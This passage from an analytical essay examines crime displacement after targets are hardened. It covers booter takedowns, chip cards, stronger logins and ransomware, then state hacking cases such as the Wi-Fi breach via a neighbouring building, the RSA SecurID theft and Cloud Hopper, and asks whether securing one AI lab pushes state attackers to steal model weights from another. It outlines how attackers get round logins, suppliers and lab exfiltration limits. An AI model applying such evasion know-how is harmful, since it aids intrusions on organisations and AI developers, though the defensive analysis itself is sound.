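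A larger operation followed on 14 December 2022 and took down 48 services, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half within 19 hours. The reopened sites received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized sites had. On 5 May 2023 the police closed 11 services, nine of which they had closed before. All 11 returned, typically within two days.

Vu and colleagues measured the attacks themselves, using four datasets. The table gives approximate weekly attacks around the first closures. The estimated falls are coefficients from their statistical model, converted from logarithms into percentages. The model allows for trend and season.

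| Source of the count | Before | After | Estimated fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys run from Cambridge | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| A second network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| Alerts from a security company's customers | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
| The services' own published figures | 55 million | 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

The first three rows count only the type of attack that these services sell most often. For other types, the security company's data showed no significant fall. The services' own figures cover all types. A service might inflate its count, but Vu and colleagues checked the figures every week, so a sudden jump would have stood out, and statistical tests in earlier research suggested that such figures were not invented.

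The estimated falls are smaller than the raw ones partly because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues warn that their estimates may still include some of this seasonal dip. In all four datasets the fall lasted at most about six weeks, and the Cambridge decoys then recorded more attacks than before. The May closures had no significant effect on any of the counts.

It is unclear who was behind the recovery. Most of it came from small new services. Some of their operators may have been newcomers, which would be perpetrator displacement, and others may have been old operators under new names. The two biggest services, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both operations but grew no faster than before, so the customers of the closed sites did not simply move to them as they had in 2018. Vu and colleagues think some customers may have found other ways to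 attack.

Earlier measures had already changed how the trade operated. The services switched to cryptocurrency when PayPal closed their accounts in 2017, and moved to their own channels on the chat services Discord and Telegram after a large hacking forum banned their advertisements. Between the two police operations, the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The second figure covers only 13 addresses, so the fall may be chance, but it is consistent with operators moving out of American reach.

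The closures had some lasting effects. Of the 48 services in the first operation, 23 never returned, and one operator wrote that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. The National Crime Agency also set up fake attack-for-hire sites that warned people who registered. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after about a week. On the largest hacking forum, people expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, and fewer claimed that the services were legal. These changes may discourage newcomers, an effect that attack counts over a few months would miss.

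Hardening may protect victims for longer than closing booters does. Many websites now pay companies to filter out attack traffic, and the attacks that booters sell work mainly on home connections and unprotected servers. A filter protects a website for as long as its owner pays for it, whereas each round of booter closures reduced attacks for six weeks at most. But a teenager without a filter can still be knocked offline by an opponent in an online game, using a booter subscription that costs only a few dollars a month.

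### Chip cards, stronger logins and backups

Chip cards, stronger logins and backups protect the victim instead of removing a supplier. Offenders found ways around all three. How each protection works indicates where the blocked crime could move, but not how much of it did.

A chip card produces a one-time code for each purchase in a shop, so a copy of its magnetic stripe is useless at a till that requires the chip. Smith and colleagues cite a 1998 warning that British chip cards would lead some fraudsters to countries that still used the stripe, such as Australia. That would be displacement to the nearest equivalent target, as when thieves moved from protected Ford minivans to the same model in another Mexican state. Fraudsters could also use stolen card numbers without turning to another country, because customers who buy by telephone or online give only the number and never use the chip.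 Fraud shifted towards these purchases.

Stronger logins require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Smith and colleagues expected these logins to send thieves to computers that still relied on passwords. This target displacement should be the main response while many accounts have only a password, because an automated attack on all accounts still succeeds on those. Once most accounts have the second proof, thieves have more reason to change their method, for example by stealing the session, the digital pass that a website gives users after login so that they need not prove their identity on every page. This resembles the burglaries for car keys that followed the immobiliser, since in both cases the thief steals what gives access instead of breaking the security.

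The theft of login sessions is some evidence that logins requiring more than a password work, because a thief has no need to steal a session if a password is enough. But one cannot tell from the number of stolen sessions whether losses fell. That would require knowing how many accounts thieves would have entered if a password had been enough.

Backups remove most of the reason to pay for encrypted files. Ransomware groups responded by copying the files first and threatening to publish them, which backups can't prevent, and some now skip the encryption altogether. This is tactical displacement, because the offender's aim and victim are the same as before. But the harm falls on different people, since a company with good backups can be working again in days while its customers or patients may find their records on the internet. Whether the change is benign or malign depends on what the files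 contain, and a company whose files aren't sensitive may now have little reason to pay at all.

### Displacement in a growing market

Loss figures for these crimes are easy to misread because online activity was growing throughout. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country introduces chip cards and annual fraud in shops falls from £100 million to £40 million, while fraud on remote purchases rises from £50 million to £120 million. Total losses have risen from £150 million to £160 million, so it could look as if all of the prevented fraud moved online, even if some of the rise came from growth in online shopping.

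But if spending on remote purchases doubled in those years, remote fraud would have reached £100 million without any displacement. Only the other £20 million, a third of the £60 million prevented in shops, could have been displaced from them. Without the chips, total losses would have been £200 million, so the chips would have saved £40 million a year even though losses rose. The figures therefore fit both complete displacement and a modest amount.

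The assumption about growth matters as much as the choice of control area in a burglary study. If the banks were also getting better at spotting remote fraud, then without displacement it should have grown more slowly than remote spending, and more of the increase would be displacement. Growth also makes diffusion of benefits hard to see, because a measure that discouraged attacks on unprotected companies would usually slow the rise in attacks rather than produce a visible fall.

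Attack-for-hire counts suffer less from this problem because they are weekly, and a market does not grow much in a few weeks. They are good evidence that suppliers recover. When victims harden their systems, there is good reason to think that offenders change their methods, but the evidence on how many move to other victims is weak. The claim that online displacement is rare therefore has no better support than the claim that it is nearly complete.

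A cleaner test would need something like the natural experiment that the European rule on immobilisers provided. A bank could require a stronger login first from customers whose account numbers end in an odd digit, and then compare thefts from both groups with thefts at a similar bank that had changed nothing.

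## How state hackers respond when targets are hardened

Nobody can run an experiment on how state attackers respond to hardened targets. Intelligence services do not publish their failures, so the evidence comes from security companies, government agencies and a few victims, and covers only intrusions that somebody noticed. A state attacker blocked at one target could pick another victim, find another way into the same one, put more time and money into the original route, or give up.

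### Orders, budgets and secrecy

State hackers usually pursue objectives set by their government, whereas criminals can take money from anyone who has it. *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, a February 2024 advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its allies, reports that hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, targeted organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. PwC UK's *Operation Cloud Hopper*, a 2017 report on the China-based hacking group APT10, found that the group's choice of victims closely matched Chinese strategic interests. Such objectives leave few substitute targets, though a second laboratory working on the same vaccine might be one.

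State groups also last a long time. APT10 had operated since at least 2009, and PwC UK concluded that it had separate teams for tasks such as writing malware, running intrusions and analysis. Such a group can work for months to get past a protection, whereas a burglar tries a locked door for a minute or so.

Espionage groups also have more reason than most criminals to stay hidden, because hackers who are noticed lose their access and may reveal what their government wants to know. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), criminals aim for speed, while espionage groups try to stay in a network for as long as possible and deliberately target equipment that defenders cannot monitor well, such as routers. The FBI (2024) and its partner agencies describe SVR hackers hiding behind anonymity networks and computers they have taken over.

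Exposure may therefore deter state groups more than extra effort does. According to PwC UK, APT10 and several related groups became less active in 2013 and 2014, and analysts widely attributed this to a public report exposing the tools of another Chinese group, APT1. In 2013 the security company FireEye also described in detail a malicious program that APT10 relied on, and the group stopped using it. The lull lasted much longer than the one after attack-for-hire sites were closed, which was six weeks at most, but by 2016 APT10 had new tools and was working on a larger scale than before. The case that exposure caused the lull rests on timing, and a change of orders could also have made several groups less active at once.

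Some state groups pick their victims less carefully. Microsoft (2025) calls Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, opportunistic because it scans the internet for vulnerable equipment and quickly attacks what it finds. A company that fixes a flaw before Silk Typhoon reaches it has probably diverted the group to another company, as happens with a ransomware group that has more potential victims than its staff can handle.

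### The same passwords at another door

The clearest documented example of state hackers responding to a protection is a Russian operation against an American organisation whose staff included experts on Ukraine. The security company Volexity found the intruders in early February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) attributes the operation to Forest Blizzard, a group associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The hackers had already obtained valid staff passwords but could not use them to get into the organisation's online services, which also required a second proof of identity.

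The office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range. They therefore broke into a nearby organisation and used one of its computers to join the Wi-Fi. After the defenders removed them, they came back through the guest Wi-Fi, which was not fully separate from the main network.

Volexity could show that the hackers were responding to hardening because the passwords that worked on the Wi-Fi were the same ones that the online services had rejected. The blocked attempt and the successful one were parts of a single operation, a link that researchers can almost never establish from crime counts. The hackers also had no other obvious reason to choose the neighbouring firm, since its main attraction was its location.

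In a count of break-ins, however, this would have looked like target displacement. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* reports that the group had broken into two neighbouring organisations. The hackers used them only to reach the real target, not as substitutes for it. None of the criminologists' six kinds of displacement quite describes such victims, yet the neighbours would probably have avoided the break-ins if the organisation across the street had had weaker logins.

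The GRU's hackers could keep trying while risking only wasted time and perhaps the secrecy of their methods. Volexity compares the attack to an operation by agents near the building, but without the risk that somebody would identify or detain them.

The case shows that a state group can respond this way, but not how often such groups do. Volexity investigates intrusions, so it sees the groups that found another way in. If a group had tried stolen passwords, failed and left, Volexity would have had no intrusion to investigate.

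### Attacking the maker of the lock

In March 2011 intruders stole information about SecurID tokens from RSA, an American security company. Tens of millions of employees around the world used these small devices, which display a changing code that the user types in along with a password. RSA later confirmed, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), that an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor, had used the stolen information.

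Lockheed said it had detected and stopped the attempt and that no customer, programme or employee personal data was compromised, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that some security experts doubted the company was revealing the full extent of the break-in, and described the attack as the only confirmed use of the stolen information at the time.

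The case that a state breached RSA rests on official statements. International Business Times' *SecurID maker says single nation behind data breach* reports that RSA's chief executive, Art Coviello, blamed two groups acting for one nation state. General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in March 2012 that China was responsible (Breaking Defense, 2012). Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China* (2012) quotes his written testimony that intruders also breached some token users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft.

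The attackers wanted to get past the token itself. Information about tokens is of little use against a company that relies on passwords, so the theft makes sense mainly as a response to stronger logins. Coviello said the attackers most likely wanted to use the information in further attacks, according to Engadget's *RSA offering SecurID replacements following Lockheed Martin attack* (2011). British thieves similarly broke into houses for car keys after immobilisers spread, but a single theft from RSA could help attackers get into thousands of companies.

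Nobody has shown publicly that the attackers first tried Lockheed with a stolen password and failed. They may have known that Lockheed used tokens and gone straight to RSA, in which case the tokens changed their route without ever blocking them. Or they may have chosen RSA because so many organisations depended on it, with Lockheed as one target among several.

The attempt also suggests that a target can protect itself against a supplier's failure with a second layer of defence that does not depend on that supplier. Lockheed credited its own intelligence centre, which did not rely on RSA, with catching the intruders. RSA offered to replace the tokens of virtually every customer.

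### Following victims into the cloud

The NCSC's 2024 advisory describes SVR hackers turning from their victims' own networks to cloud services, where organisations rent computing from another company. It says the hackers "have to move beyond" their traditional ways in, such as exploiting flaws in software on a victim's premises, because the victims have moved to the cloud. This would count as displacement only if the victims had moved for security reasons, and the NCSC attributes their move to modernisation.

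Moving to the cloud still made the old route harder. An organisation's own network usually exposes more to attackers than a cloud service does, because intruders must log in to the service before they can reach most of it. The NCSC therefore advises organisations in the cloud to focus on preventing that first login.

The advisory also describes two smaller changes of method, each a direct response to a specific defence. When network defences got better at spotting suspicious connections, the SVR's hackers made their traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. In another incident, after defenders made every user reset their password, the hackers got back in through accounts that nobody used any more. The NCSC does not set out its evidence for the first change, so readers have to rely on the agencies' judgement.

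The NCSC reports that rules about which devices could join a cloud system sometimes kept the SVR out. It does not report what the hackers did next, which would be the most useful fact in the advisory for a study of displacement.

The advisory also lists new kinds of victim, including aviation, education, local councils and military organisations, alongside the governments, think tanks, healthcare and energy organisations that the SVR already targeted. The NCSC calls this an expansion and reports no fall in attacks on the earlier targets. It could be target displacement, with the SVR turning to councils because ministries had become too hard to attack, but new orders from Moscow or a larger staff would also explain the change.

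### Suppliers with many customers

Managed service providers run IT systems for other companies, usually with direct access to their networks. PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems found that APT10 had attacked several of these providers from 2016 onwards, and probably from as early as 2014, in a campaign the two firms called Operation Cloud Hopper. The United States charged two Chinese members of the group, and CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)* reports that Britain, Australia and New Zealand also said APT10 acted for the Chinese government, which denied it.

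Before it attacked managed IT service providers, APT10 was known for targeting governments and American defence contractors directly. PwC UK says the providers were attractive because one successful break-in might open the networks of thousands of other organisations. BAE Systems' *APT10* (2017) similarly describes a large provider as a hub. Neither source identifies a customer whose defences had previously blocked APT10.

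Other details also count against reading APT10's use of suppliers as a response to hardening. APT10 continued its attacks on governments and defence contractors, and at the same time ran a separate campaign directly against Japanese organisations. PwC UK notes that the approach was not new. Attackers had gone through suppliers in 2011, when they broke into a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and in 2013, when they stole from the American retailer Target.

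Defences may have influenced how APT10 removed stolen data. It sent the data out through the providers' networks, which avoided the defences on customers' own networks. The group's tools had recently been exposed, so it would have had good reason to want a route that was harder to detect, but this is only a guess about its motives.

Microsoft reported that from late 2024 Silk Typhoon broke into companies that manage passwords, cloud applications and data for others, and used what it stole to enter their customers' systems. The customers it reached were mostly state and local governments and IT companies. The information it sought included American government policy and documents about law enforcement investigations.

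Microsoft calls this a shift in tactics but does not name a protection that caused it. In January 2025 Silk Typhoon was still using the kind of attack it had carried out since 2021, this time exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access product. Microsoft told the manufacturer, which quickly fixed the flaw. The fix cannot have caused the shift, which had started the year before. Silk Typhoon seems to have added a new way in while continuing to use the old one.

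### Reach or response

State hackers may attack a supplier because its customers have become too hard to enter directly, or because the supplier was always the better target, since it gives access to many of them. The attack alone does not show which explanation is correct.

An investigator who arrives after a break-in at a supplier sees the same thing whether or not better security at the supplier's customers led the attackers there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has orders to spy on 12 organisations that share an IT supplier, and that breaking into the supplier takes 60 weeks of work. If each organisation takes 10 weeks to enter directly, the group needs 120 weeks for all of them, so going through the supplier takes less work even if no customer has ever improved its security. But if each organisation used to take 4 weeks, the group needed only 48 weeks to enter them all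 directly, and it had no reason to attack the supplier until better security raised the time per organisation to 10 weeks.

If the group wants only one of the 12, it would choose the supplier only if that target took more than 60 weeks to enter directly. An intermediary that leads to a single target is therefore a stronger sign of hardening than one that leads to hundreds. The Volexity case fits this, because the neighbours had no customers to exploit and offered a way into only a few nearby buildings. Cloud Hopper is at the other extreme. RSA is in between, since the tokens had many users but only a few attacks are known to have followed.

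Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Customers' own records may show that the same group tried to enter directly and failed before it attacked the supplier. Volexity had this evidence, and the published accounts of the RSA, Cloud Hopper and Silk Typhoon attacks do not include it.
- If hardening is the cause, the group should use the supplier to reach well-protected customers and keep entering weak ones directly. If reach is the cause, it should use the supplier for both.
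- Timing would help where organisations improve their security on different dates. If a government made its ministries adopt stronger logins one at a time, attacks through suppliers should rise for each ministry after its own date and not before.
- A record of the group's planning, such as leaked messages or orders, could give the reason directly.

Direct attacks that continue are only weak evidence against hardening as the cause, because a well-funded state group can afford both routes at once.

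Based on public evidence, reach better explains why the attackers in both Cloud Hopper and Silk Typhoon targeted suppliers. Cloud Hopper's investigators give it as the reason, and direct attacks continued in both cases. If attackers choose suppliers for their reach, a customer that improves its security does not send them to its supplier, because they were going there anyway. The supplier does become a larger share of the customer's remaining risk.

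### Harder targets and unknown flaws

State attackers can also stay with a hardened product and spend more on breaking it. The best figures on this come from Google's yearly count of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the maker has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The table shows where the flaws were and some of the groups that used them.

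| Zero-days used in attacks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 78 | 90 |
| Enterprise products, such as firewalls and business software | 36 (46%) | 43 (48%) |
| Consumer products, such as phones and browsers | 42 (54%) | 47 (52%) |
| Operating systems of computers and phones | 31 | 39 |
| Attributed to China-linked espionage groups | 5 | at least 10 |
| Attributed to groups seeking money | 5 | 9 |

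Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the exploited zero-days counted in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' hardening works, but add that attackers have also got better at hiding. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100, while the share in enterprise products has reached a record. These figures fit the hydraulic view, in which attackers pushed out of browsers move to firewalls, but they don't prove it.

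A change in the number of zero-days exploited in each type of product doesn't prove that attackers have switched targets, because different groups attack different products. The companies that sell spyware to governments have mostly kept working on phones and browsers. China-linked groups have kept focusing on security and network equipment, which accounted for just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups in 2025. The totals can therefore shift because one group becomes more active than another.

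The yearly totals are also small. As with burglary counts, chance alone can easily move a total of about 40 by a dozen, so a rise from 36 to 43 is well within the normal range, as is a rise of two percentage points in the share. Charrier and colleagues also warn that defenders can rarely monitor network equipment well, so the true number of flaws there is probably higher.

Hardening can even increase the count of exploited flaws. Phone makers have added so many protections that some attacks now need three or more flaws in a row. If there were nine one-flaw attacks one year and five three-flaw attacks the next, the count would rise from 9 to 15 although the number of attacks had almost halved. The actual count for phones also rose from 9 to 15 between 2024 and 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise partly to longer chains, better detection of complete chains and new techniques for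 getting past protections.

The best sign in these data that attackers respond to hardening comes from browsers, which isolate each web page so that a malicious one cannot take over the computer. All the methods of escaping this isolation that Charrier and colleagues examined from 2025 used weaknesses in the operating system or the hardware, and none relied on a general flaw in the isolation itself. Attackers still targeted people through their browsers but avoided the part that the makers had strengthened. This is tactical displacement with the same victims, as in the Volexity case.

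A government that cannot find zero-day flaws itself can buy attacks that use them. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues for the first time attributed more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Hardening a phone therefore raises the price of an attack, but a rich state may still pay it.

Some groups may be preparing for future attacks. In 2025 hackers linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including the source code of their products. Charrier and colleagues think the hackers could use what they stole to find new flaws and then attack the companies' customers. RSA's customers faced a similar risk after hackers stole from that company in 2011.

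### Did anybody change victim?

None of these cases shows a state group giving up on a protected organisation and attacking a similar, weaker one instead. The SVR's move to new kinds of victim comes closest, but nothing links it to a successful defence. Silk Typhoon probably makes such switches, since it tends to attack whatever its scans find, but Microsoft does not describe one.

Investigators would probably not notice if hackers switched targets. Volexity worked for one organisation, and if the GRU had turned to a different group of Ukraine experts, another security company might have handled that break-in without knowing about the first. Security companies also write mainly about methods, because their customers can use them to defend themselves. Microsoft, for instance, published a report in September 2026 entitled *Star Blizzard refines phishing and malware delivery with the RedFlick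 technique*. Companies have much less reason to list the organisations that a group tried and abandoned.

As with ransomware groups, whether state groups switch victims probably depends on whether they are short of staff or short of targets. A group that has orders to spy on ten organisations but staff for only five can start on a sixth when a defence blocks it at one. A group with enough staff for all ten is already attacking the other nine, so the freed staff can look for another way into the organisation that blocked them.

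## Would hardening one AI lab send state attackers to another developer?

The claim that better security at one AI lab would only move the theft to another depends on four premises:

1. The attacker wants a capability that several developers have.
2. It can tell which of them is easier to attack.
3. It cannot attack all of them, so it has to choose.
4. Theft from its second choice would do about as much harm.

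A spy who needs one particular company's secrets has no other company to target instead. Hardening one lab also cannot send a state to a second lab that it is already attacking.

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI lab, made a related point when it called the security of frontier models "a collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if the others do not take them too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further, saying that some protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

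Neither statement assumes that attackers move to another developer. If a state steals a similar model from a rival, the public faces the same danger whether or not the state would have attacked that rival anyway. The 2026 wording seems too strong, because protecting one lab better still lowers the total chance of a theft unless enough of the attacks move to other developers.

### What the attacker wants

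Several companies offer most of what a state would want from a frontier model, such as help with writing software or finding security flaws. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, reports that the leading models of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80 per cent in early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Any of the three would have suited a thief who wanted a model that could write software well.

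One coding test is a narrow basis for calling the companies equal, and a developer can pull ahead. Anthropic reported 93 per cent on the same test for its later model, Mythos. The Forum cites a forecast in which the best score rose from about 60 to 87 per cent between early 2025 and early 2026. At that pace, a 13-point lead equals about six months of progress, though this conversion is rough because scores bunch together near the top of a test.

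Even unusual capabilities may not belong to one company for long. In December 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, which protect financial systems and national security information, among other things. A foreign intelligence service that wanted this capability would have had at least two companies to steal it from.

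Some attackers want something that only one developer has. Anthropic makes a national security version of Claude, which runs on classified networks for users with security clearance. A spy who wanted to learn how to mislead that model would gain much less from stealing Google's model weights.

A state may also want the methods behind a model more than the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A state that has stolen one model's weights gains little from stealing those of another with similar abilities, but a second company's training methods may still be useful to a state that already has the first's. A state that wants to build its own models therefore has a reason to spy on every developer, even after it has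 succeeded at one.

The first premise is sound for model weights when the attacker wants general ability, but much weaker for research methods and for models that matter because of who uses them.

### What outsiders can see of a lab's security

Developers publish a good deal about how they protect weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 11 developers whose published safety policies cover the security of weights. These policies are commitments, so an attacker who reads them learns much more about what a company has promised than about what it has built.

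Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights, and a block on software the company has not approved in advance. Anthropic also said that its protections did not yet cover state attackers who can string together previously unknown flaws, because stopping them would take more investment than it had made so far.

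In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's blog, says level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The RAND study behind the scale listed 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and classed attackers from opportunistic criminals up to the best-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

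These ratings may be wrong. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic said RAND made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

Even if the ratings are right, they do not help an attacker choose between the two companies, because both scored about the same. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 similarly said that no leading developer had reached the level of security needed against state attackers. From public information, then, every lab looks exposed to a strong state, and none looks much weaker than the rest.

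News of security lapses is a poor guide too, because a company that publishes its lapses can look worse than one that keeps quiet about them. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights.

A state has better sources than newspapers, because its intelligence service can look for insiders who are willing to talk. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, concluded that some leading labs had very weak defences against espionage. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs.

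A state can also test the labs directly, since its hackers lose little when an attempt fails. But they learn only about the outer defences from a failed login. They would discover Anthropic's limit on outgoing data only after finding the weights, which run to several terabytes, and starting to copy them. They could spend months getting into the lab that looked easier and then find that they could not get the weights out.

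Attackers therefore probably have only a rough idea of which lab is weakest. That makes them less likely to avoid a hardened lab from the start, much as American car thieves could not avoid cars with a hidden LoJack. But they can still move to another lab after they fail, so hiding a lab's protection may only delay displacement until they have spent time and money on that lab.

### One target or all of them

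A state group has less need than a burglar to choose between targets. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a Chinese state group used Anthropic's coding tool in attacks on about 30 organisations in 2025, including technology companies, and broke into a few of them. Thirty is well over twice the number of developers whose policies METR counted, so one group could evidently try to attack every frontier developer.

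Attempting a break-in is much easier than copying terabytes of weights unnoticed, so those 30 targets do not show that a group could steal weights from several labs at once. But skilled labour seems to be getting less scarce. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. The New York Times reported in December that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American agencies with an AI tool called Artex, which lets its users attack many organisations in rapid succession. Beijing denies such accusations.

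The range of known targets also suggests that China is not choosing between labs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Google found in September 2026 that Chinese attempts to steal AI research extended beyond the labs to government, military, healthcare and media organisations that use AI. Another group with links to China tried to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at think tanks, universities and law firms. If China can spare people for this work, it is unlikely to be leaving a leading developer alone for lack of staff.

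Other resources are scarce even for a large state. It may have only one recruit inside the industry, or know of only one flaw in a particular firewall that the manufacturer hasn't discovered. If it uses the flaw at one lab and the lab notices, the manufacturer will issue a fix and the flaw becomes useless everywhere else. An attacker in this position does have to choose a target, and better security at one lab could change its choice.

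Hardening one lab may redirect a state that has only one good team, but a state already attacking every developer has no new target to switch to. If that state needs only one copy of a frontier model, whether it gets one may depend on the least protected developer. Its overall chance of success is at least as high as its chance there, however secure the others are.

The premise that attackers must choose between developers is weakest for the largest states, which are also the most likely to get past a lab's defences.

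### How many months a second-best theft would yield

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. A closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps secret, is worth stealing only if it is better than the open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap by how long ago the best closed models reached the score that the best open-weight model has now.

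Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its general index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its other measurements, listed in *Open-weight models*, show a longer lag on particular skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds a slightly shorter lag for one Chinese model.

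| Measure | Open-weight lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, hacking and computer security | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

These figures probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests underestimated it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's average, four months would become nearly eight. According to the same analysis, some companies that host open models run them badly, which could make the models' private test results look worse than they should. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's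 open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single number because it hides which abilities the open models have and which they lack.

Stealing the second-best developer's model gives a thief that model's lead over open-weight models, which is the leader's lead over them minus the gap between the two developers. If the top developers are level, as their coding scores suggested in early 2026, the thief gains the full lead of four months in general ability, or six to seven in hacking. If the second developer is three months behind, the thief gains about one month in general ability and three to four in hacking. If the leader is six months ahead, as Mythos seemed to be on the coding test, the thief would gain hardly anything by stealing a rival's model.

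Public comparisons also leave out models that a company has built but not released, which a thief inside its systems could take. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) notes that Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Anthropic's best released model on a general index, though he suspects this understates its lead. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and the released model 50.3. If other developers also hold back models, a theft from any of them could be worth more than the table suggests.

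Months are also an imperfect measure of harm. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. If two developers' models have both passed the same level, stealing either could be about equally dangerous, even if one is several months better. If only the leader's model has passed it, a thief who ends up with the runner-up's model does much less damage. Displacement would then be benign, in Barr and Pease's sense, until the runner-up caught up.

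### Two developers, one of them hardened

Suppose two developers each face an independent 40 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent. If the first developer cuts its risk to 10 per cent, that chance falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 46 per cent. It returns to 64 per cent only if the second developer's risk rises to 60 per cent.

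The first developer has removed 30 percentage points of risk. The gain would disappear if 20 of those points, or two thirds, moved to the second developer. The table compares this share with the displaced shares that economists estimated for car thieves and bank robbers.

| What happens after the first lab hardens | Second lab's risk | Chance of at least one theft | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
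| Before hardening | 40% | 64% | 0.80 |
| Shared warnings protect the second lab too | 30% | 37% | 0.40 |
| No displacement | 40% | 46% | 0.50 |
| A third moves, as with Dutch cars | 50% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 56 per cent moves, as with Italian banks | 57% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Two thirds moves | 60% | 64% | 0.70 |
| All of it moves | 70% | 73% | 0.80 |

Complete displacement makes at least one theft more likely, although the expected number of thefts stays the same. Before hardening, there was a 16 per cent chance that both labs would lose their weights in the same year, and the second theft would have added little to what the attacker had. After complete displacement that chance is 7 per cent, so the same expected number of thefts is spread over more years. If one stolen model is enough for the attacker, complete displacement is worse than no hardening. If each theft does separate harm, for instance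 because different states are stealing, the expected number is the better guide, and hardening helps unless all of the risk moves.

The result also depends on which lab hardens. Suppose that the leading lab's model is six months ahead of open-weight models, the runner-up's is three months ahead, and an attacker that steals both uses the better one. Before either lab hardens, the attacker gains an average of 3.1 months a year. If the leader hardens and the runner-up's risk rises to 60 per cent, the average gain falls to 2.2 months, even though a theft from at least one lab is as likely as before. If the runner-up hardens instead and the leader's risk rises to 60 per cent, the average gain rises to 3.7 months. Displacement is therefore a much bigger worry when the weaker developer hardens first.

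Real thefts would not be independent. If both labs rely on the same software, and an attacker with a flaw in it gets into both or neither, the chance of at least one theft starts at 40 per cent instead of 64. Cutting the first lab's risk to 10 per cent then leaves that chance at 40 per cent, because the attacker still gets into the second lab whenever the flaw works. The more the labs have in common, the less one of them can reduce the overall risk by hardening alone, whether or not any attacker switches targets.

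### Waiting for open weights

An attacker that fails to steal a model can use an open-weight one, which anybody can download, or wait for a better one. By Epoch AI's measurements, open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, or six to seven months behind in hacking. If an attacker only wants to use a model, even perfect security at every lab would therefore delay it by about that long, or perhaps twice as long if public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models.

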